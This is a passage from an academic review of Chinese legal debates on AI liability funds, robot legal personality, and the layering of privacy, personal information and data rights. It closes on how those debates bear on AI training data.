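Feng Jue (not Feng Jie, who rejects AI personality for lack of will) objects to the proposal on financial grounds in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*. Feng Jue argues that a company's separate fund is justified, even though it may disadvantage some creditors, because it gathers scattered money into a business. A fund for each machine would split up money that was already together and add nothing to the total. The paper is about self-driving cars, but the argument applies equally to care robots.

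In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer sells 1,000 robots and sets up a 200,000-yuan compensation fund for each, or 200 million yuan in all. Ten robots each cause a loss of 500,000 yuan in a year. Their funds pay 2 million, leaving the victims 3 million short, while 198 million stays unused in the other robots' funds. If the robots shared one pool, 5 million yuan would cover every loss that year, or 5,000 yuan per robot before running costs.

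Insurance already pools money in this way, so this part of the objection does not defeat Shi's scheme. The other part, that the scheme limits how much the victim can recover, still stands. Insurance without legal personality for AI would give the patient the same 200,000 yuan and let him claim the rest from a liable manufacturer.

Feng Jue also considers a Roman precedent, in which a father could give a son or slave a fund to trade with and was liable for the resulting debts only up to the fund's value. But the son or slave was a human being who used the fund to do business, whereas a robot's liability fund is mainly held to cover accidents. Feng concedes that a self-driving car could earn fares, but running each car as a separate business would cost more than running a fleet.

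Feng opposes replacing liability with an industry-wide fund at this stage, although a fund would avoid splitting the money machine by machine. Supporters point to the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease covered. Bad reactions to vaccines are rare and fairly evenly spread, so the cost is predictable. But a software failure could disable many self-driving cars at once, so a fund for them would tend to have either too much money or too little. Feng finds nuclear power a closer comparison, though reactors, unlike cars, operate in closed, controlled surroundings. The American vaccine and nuclear schemes also both depend on strict safety regulation to keep accidents down. Without liability, manufacturers of an immature technology would have less reason to improve it.

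Feng therefore lets manufacturers insure themselves or set up a joint fund, but would keep all their assets available to victims. If the care robot was defective, its manufacturer would owe the patient the full 500,000 yuan, with 200,000 coming from the insurer and the rest from the company. This is better for him than a robot with capped assets, but it does not help him if there was neither fault nor defect, because the manufacturer then owes him nothing. A compulsory insurance pool for such accidents, alongside full liability for fault and defects, would compensate him without making the robot a legal subject.

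## Privacy, personal information and data as three layers of rights

The care robot that dropped its patient would also have recorded his weight, his gait and perhaps his diagnosis, and Peng has argued in detail about who may use such records. Peng and Yang start from confusion in the courts, where judges used "privacy", "personal information" and "data" almost interchangeably. In one case, Pang Lipeng had a friend book him a flight with China Eastern. The booking listed the friend's number as the contact, but the cancellation notice reached Pang's own phone. The court accepted that a name and phone number were not traditionally private, but it protected them as privacy once someone had combined them with his itinerary, because big data had made such matching much easier. In disputes between companies over data, the courts mostly avoided naming a right and applied unfair competition law instead.

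### The three layers

Peng and Yang sort information by how strongly the person wants to keep it to themselves and how closely it points to them:

- Privacy covers what a person does not want others to know, such as their sexual orientation or genetic makeup. The right is purely a personality right, and companies may not use the information commercially.
- Personal information covers what a person is willing to let others know but not to let them misuse. It too falls under a personality right, but it contains some property value, which others may use with consent.
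- Data, in their narrow sense, is information whose link to individuals has been cut, usually in bulk. The right in it is purely a property right, and the holder can sell it freely.

Computer scientists draw a different distinction, in which data are symbols and information is what the symbols mean. Peng and Yang see no legal use for it, because a company that copies a rival's files wants their contents. They therefore treat "personal data" and "personal information" as the same thing.

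A telephone number can belong to any of the three layers. Normally it is personal information, since people give out their numbers so that others can call them. It may be private if its owner does secret work or keeps the line for family. Once a company has de-identified it, so that it no longer directly identifies anyone, it is data. The layer depends on the owner's attitude and on what others have done to the number. This matches how people feel about their numbers, but a company with a list of numbers cannot tell which ones their owners consider private.

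### What a company may use

Peng and Yang want companies to set up a dedicated unit to make this judgment in advance, in roughly the following order:

1. The company asks whether the person might regard the information as private. If so, it may not use it commercially, although the law may allow its use for public safety, as with medical information during the Covid-19 epidemic.
2. If the information is not private, the company needs the person's consent or another lawful ground.
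3. If it then uses the information as it stands, it has only a right of use.
4. If it also de-identifies the information, it can acquire a data property right.

The company's judgment is provisional, and if the person disagrees, a court decides. Peng and Yang also count some information as data from the start because it contains almost no personality interest, such as restaurant reviews on the website Dianping. They dismiss the personality interest in these reviews too quickly, since someone who reviews a different noodle shop on the same street every week reveals roughly where they live.

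Peng and Yang admit that consent is the weakest step. Users have to agree or stay off the service, so their agreement protects them very little. Peng and Yang leave better forms of consent to later work, but they propose that companies pay for the information they obtain. The state would collect the money through a tax, a fund or a trust and spend it to benefit the people the information came from.

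Collective payment makes sense because the individual sums are so small. If a platform earned 50 million yuan a year from information about 10 million users and gave up a tenth of it, each user would receive half a yuan. A trust fits the idea best of the three vehicles because a trustee owes duties to particular beneficiaries, while tax revenue can be absorbed into the general budget. The proposal does not set a rate or explain how to value the information. Payment would not fix bad consent either, because a company can pay the levy without asking users for permission.

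### De-identified but still personal

The scheme has trouble separating personal information from data. Peng and Yang accept that de-identified information is still personal information, because someone with additional information could recognise the person. Only anonymised information falls outside the category. Yet they make de-identification the minimum condition for a data property right, and describe the resulting data as retaining no personality interest. They choose de-identification on the practical ground that nobody can guarantee anonymisation, while de-identification techniques are fairly mature.

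A supermarket might replace the names on 10,000 loyalty cards with codes, keep the key and sell the purchase records. If one cardholder is a nurse who buys the same breakfast at 5:40 every morning after her night shift, anyone who knows her can identify her record. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 exempts only anonymised information, so she still has rights over that record, although Peng and Yang's account now treats it as the supermarket's pure property.

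They answer that information returns to the personal or private layer as soon as somebody identifies the person. A property right could plausibly end when a certain event happens, but here the buyer cannot control the event, because another company might publish a second dataset that identifies the nurse. It would be more consistent to say that the supermarket has a property right against rivals who copy its records, while the nurse keeps her personality right against everyone, including the supermarket. The word "minimum" allows that reading, but data would then no longer be a separate layer with only property in it.

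### How a personality right produces property value

Peng holds that personality and property are incommensurable, so he has to explain how a personality right can contain anything worth money. In 2021 he published *论个人信息的双重法律属性* ("The dual legal nature of personal information") in *清华法学*. The details of its argument are unconfirmed, but Peng and Li Dongyu set out the theory in a 2025 article on innovation in Chinese personality-rights law, *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达*.

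Peng and Li begin with an actor who licenses her face. She is licensing the value of her fame, which attaches to her likeness from outside. An ordinary shopper has no fame to license, but Peng and Li argue that the shopper's information has a "property gene" (财产基因) from the start, because it is useful, scarce, controllable and able to circulate. Until someone activates the gene, it is inseparable from the personality right and can't be traded. Companies activate it by collecting and analysing the information, and only the resulting property interest can be bought and sold.

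On this account the shopper and the company share the value, so the shopper's consent is an agreement between two parties with a stake in the same thing, not a transfer. Peng and Li conclude that the strictness of consent should vary. Companies would need full informed consent to process sensitive information or make automated decisions about someone. More ordinary uses would require a weaker form of consent, with the person keeping powers such as withdrawing it. This partly fills the gap left in 2020, though it gives the weakest protection against the uses that people notice least.

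The gene metaphor describes when the value appears, but it is less good at explaining why the shopper should have a share. The 2024 article *个人数据的财产权归属* ("Who owns the property in personal data") argues that personal data has predictive value only at scale and that users have already received a service in return. It would give the property interest to companies, except in data that a user generates alone. The point about scale is weak, because ten million records worth very little each still make up all of the value. The point about services is stronger, but it does not cover companies that the user has never dealt with.

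Peng's theory is also awkward to apply when a court awards damages. Peng and Li observe that courts can rarely put a price on personal information unless a contract has already done so. Until the law has a proper way to share the value of personal information, they would let courts use damages for mental distress to cover the financial loss as well. Courts would drop the usual requirement that the distress be serious and award more than token sums. Peng and Li call this an expedient. It would help claimants, but it would require courts to treat a loss of property as a kind of distress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two are incommensurable.

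Ding Xiaodong (2020) uses a very similar phrase for a different idea in *个人信息的双重属性与行为主义规制* ("The dual attributes of personal information and the regulation of conduct"). Ding's two attributes are individual and social, because information concerns one person but also circulates among others, who have their own reasons to use it. He therefore wants the law to set reasonable limits on collection and use in each context. A doctor may discuss a patient with a colleague, for instance, but not with the patient's employer. Ding's distinction leads to questions about who should be able to pass information to whom, whereas Peng's duality concerns two kinds of value in the same information and so leads to questions about what a company can trade.

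### Identification by algorithm

Peng (2023) confines the personal information right to disputes involving algorithms. In the paper's abstract, he also counts information as personal only if algorithms identify the person. He contrasts this with natural identification, the ordinary way people recognise each other. He rejects the common view that a claimant whose privacy and personal information rights overlap can simply choose between them.

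Peng and Li explain that algorithms matter so much because they can combine details that barely identify someone offline, such as sex or occupation, and base decisions on the result. Traditional personality rights deal with details that identify a person to other human beings, such as a name or face. The harm from algorithms also tends to be small for each person and spread over a very large number of people, whereas traditional personality rights provide compensation only after someone has been injured.

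A case cited in 2020 shows what the narrowing would change. Wang Xikui posted the judgment from his dispute with Ding Zhiling on a residential compound's noticeboard and a public online account, among other places, without removing Ding Zhiling's details. The court held that he had not infringed privacy, because these were only the basic details on an identity card and were already public, but that he had infringed the right in personal information. The abstract does not discuss this case, so applying Peng's 2023 test to it is an inference. People reading a noticeboard identify a neighbour without an algorithm, so the claim over the noticeboard would fail. The claim over the online post is harder to decide, because a platform's algorithms may have recommended the post or made it searchable, but Wang Xikui did not use an algorithm to identify anyone.

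If the online claim also failed, Ding Zhiling could rely on neither privacy nor the personal information right. The general personality right in the Civil Code might fill the gap. Peng and Li describe it as a safety net for any interest in freedom or dignity that has no named right. That would be a reasonable result, but Ding Zhiling would have to show that posting the details was an affront to dignity. The court that heard the case did not require this.

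The test is also narrower than the Code, whose definition of personal information covers records kept "electronically or in other forms", so a paper list of names and addresses clearly qualifies. Peng's proposal therefore works better as an argument for changing the law, or for reading it restrictively, than as a description of it. In the telephone example, a number in a friend's contact list was personal information in 2020, but under the 2023 test it would probably fall outside the right until an algorithm used it.

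### Sensitive information

In 2020, Peng and Yang wanted to drop "sensitive personal information" as a legal category because they thought privacy already covered it. In their view, companies could at most use the label to help predict what people would regard as private. The legislature instead defined sensitive information in the 2021 law. Wang Liming (2022) explains in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* that a company may process such information only for a specific purpose and with separate consent. Wang finds that it overlaps with private information but is not identical to it.

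Information can be sensitive without being private. The law counts all personal information about children under fourteen as sensitive, including the name of a child's school, even if every neighbour knows it. *我国私密信息保护模式的再造* (2024), an article on how to protect private information, accepts that information can be private, sensitive or both. For information that is both, it would apply the privacy rules to the personality interest and the personal information rules to the property interest. This uses the split between personality and property that Peng favours, but within a single piece of information.

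Peng's later work has moved closer to the 2021 law. Peng and Li propose graded consent, under which companies may use sensitive information commercially if they obtain strict consent. The 2020 scheme placed such information largely under privacy and closed it to commercial use. The change matters for medical AI because a strict reading of the 2020 scheme would prevent a company from training a commercial diagnostic system on patients' scans, while the 2021 law allows patients to consent separately to that use.

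### One right for both interests, or a public-law right

Cheng Xiao (2024), a civil lawyer at Tsinghua University, rejects the separation of information from data. In *论个人数据经济利益的归属与法律保护*, he calls them two sides of the same object and argues that a single personality right protects both the mental and the economic interests in it. On his view, individuals would need no separate ownership right, but companies would not get the whole economic benefit. Cheng says consent and a licence have different legal effects, and he holds that the individual's right limits the company's property right.

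This is simpler than Peng's theory, because the actor's face and the shopper's record work in the same way and there is no gene to activate. It also handles the supermarket case better, since the nurse keeps the right after the sale. However, buyers of large datasets might have to deal with thousands of continuing economic claims. Peng's shift from "pure property" in 2020 to shared value in 2025 brings him closer to Cheng, but he still insists that the property interest is distinct from the personality right.

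Zhou Hanhua (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks civil lawyers chose the wrong kind of right. In *个人信息保护的法律定位* ("The legal position of personal information protection"), Zhou argues that a right to control personal information belongs to public law. A personality right binds everybody, so people would need consent before forming an impression of an acquaintance, which would be absurd. Data protection laws therefore target organisations that process information automatically, and the European Union's regulation exempts household activities.

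Zhou's stronger argument is about enforcement. A person who sues over a personality right normally has to prove harm, which is very difficult when a company has mishandled millions of records. A regulator can penalise the company for breaking its duties even if no individual can show a loss, and it can act before any harm occurs. Peng and Li ease the burden on claimants by presuming fault and making distress damages easier to obtain, but a claim for half a yuan is still too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

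Oddly, Peng's 2023 test brings him close to Zhou on what the law should cover, because both exclude ordinary human recognition and focus on machine processing. Wang Yuan (2022), in *数据权力视野下个人信息保护的趋向*, draws a similar boundary but has little confidence in consent. Wang sees the real problem as the power of those who process information, and would restrain that power directly instead of giving individuals more rights.

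The 2021 law does not settle the argument between Peng and Zhou. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, reads it as creating a new public-law right that includes powers to see, copy, correct and delete information. But the law also lets individuals sue for damages, and Wang Qinghua accepts that it works together with the Civil Code. A legislature can provide both a regulator to protect people and a right for them to sue, so Zhou's points about enforcement better support adding public law to Peng's scheme than abandoning the personality right.

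### Data rights without ownership fixed in advance

The remaining dispute is about what companies may do with each other's data. In 2020, Peng and Yang described company data as private property, arguing that otherwise it would make no sense for a company to object when a rival scraped it. Peng is more cautious in the abstract of his 2026 paper. He still calls for a legitimate account of how personal information acquires property value, but warns against blind faith in settling ownership beforehand. He argues that the law should instead weigh the labour of those who process data, the efficient use of data, and fairness in distributing the benefits.

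These considerations might apply, for example, to a platform that has spent two years cleaning records of restaurant orders. A competitor copies the whole set, a university asks for a sample, and a restaurant wants the records of its own orders. An owner with full control could refuse all three. On Peng's approach, the platform's labour counts heavily against the competitor. Efficiency favours the university, because its research takes nothing away from the platform. Fair distribution favours the restaurant.

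This puts Peng between two positions. Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, wants legislation that protects the prior rights of the people and businesses that data comes from, and gives processors property rights to hold, use, profit from and dispose of it. Wang thinks this would reward labour and encourage trade. Zhou Hanhua (2023) replies in *数据确权的误区* ("The mistake of assigning rights in data") that data is better suited to liability rules, under which a wrongdoer pays compensation but nobody holds a general veto, because parties who each held part of the right could block one another and leave the data unused. Ding Xiaodong (2023), in *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构*, also prefers to regulate conduct, because many parties have interests in the same data and its value depends on context.

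Peng shares Wang's respect for labour and Zhou and Ding's doubts that ownership can settle everything. But the abstract does not specify which consideration prevails when they conflict, and a company deciding whether to pay for a dataset needs to know what it would be buying. The abstract also mentions only the labour of processors. Diners who write reviews work too, and their claim would have to come under fair distribution.

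The balance matters for AI because AI depends on data. Peng and Yang therefore conclude that companies should share data within reasonable limits while keeping it as private property. Peng and Li make the point about large language models in particular, whose training increasingly depends on personal data. Peng's 2026 emphasis on efficient use suits developers better than a right that lets one holder stop everyone else from using the data.

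The layers also create a requirement that developers may find hard to meet. If a company trains a model on de-identified messages and the model later produces a real person's telephone number, the number becomes personal information again under the 2020 scheme, and the person can object to its use. The company can't delete the number from the model as it would delete a row from a database, and blocking it in the model's answers may leave it recoverable by other means.
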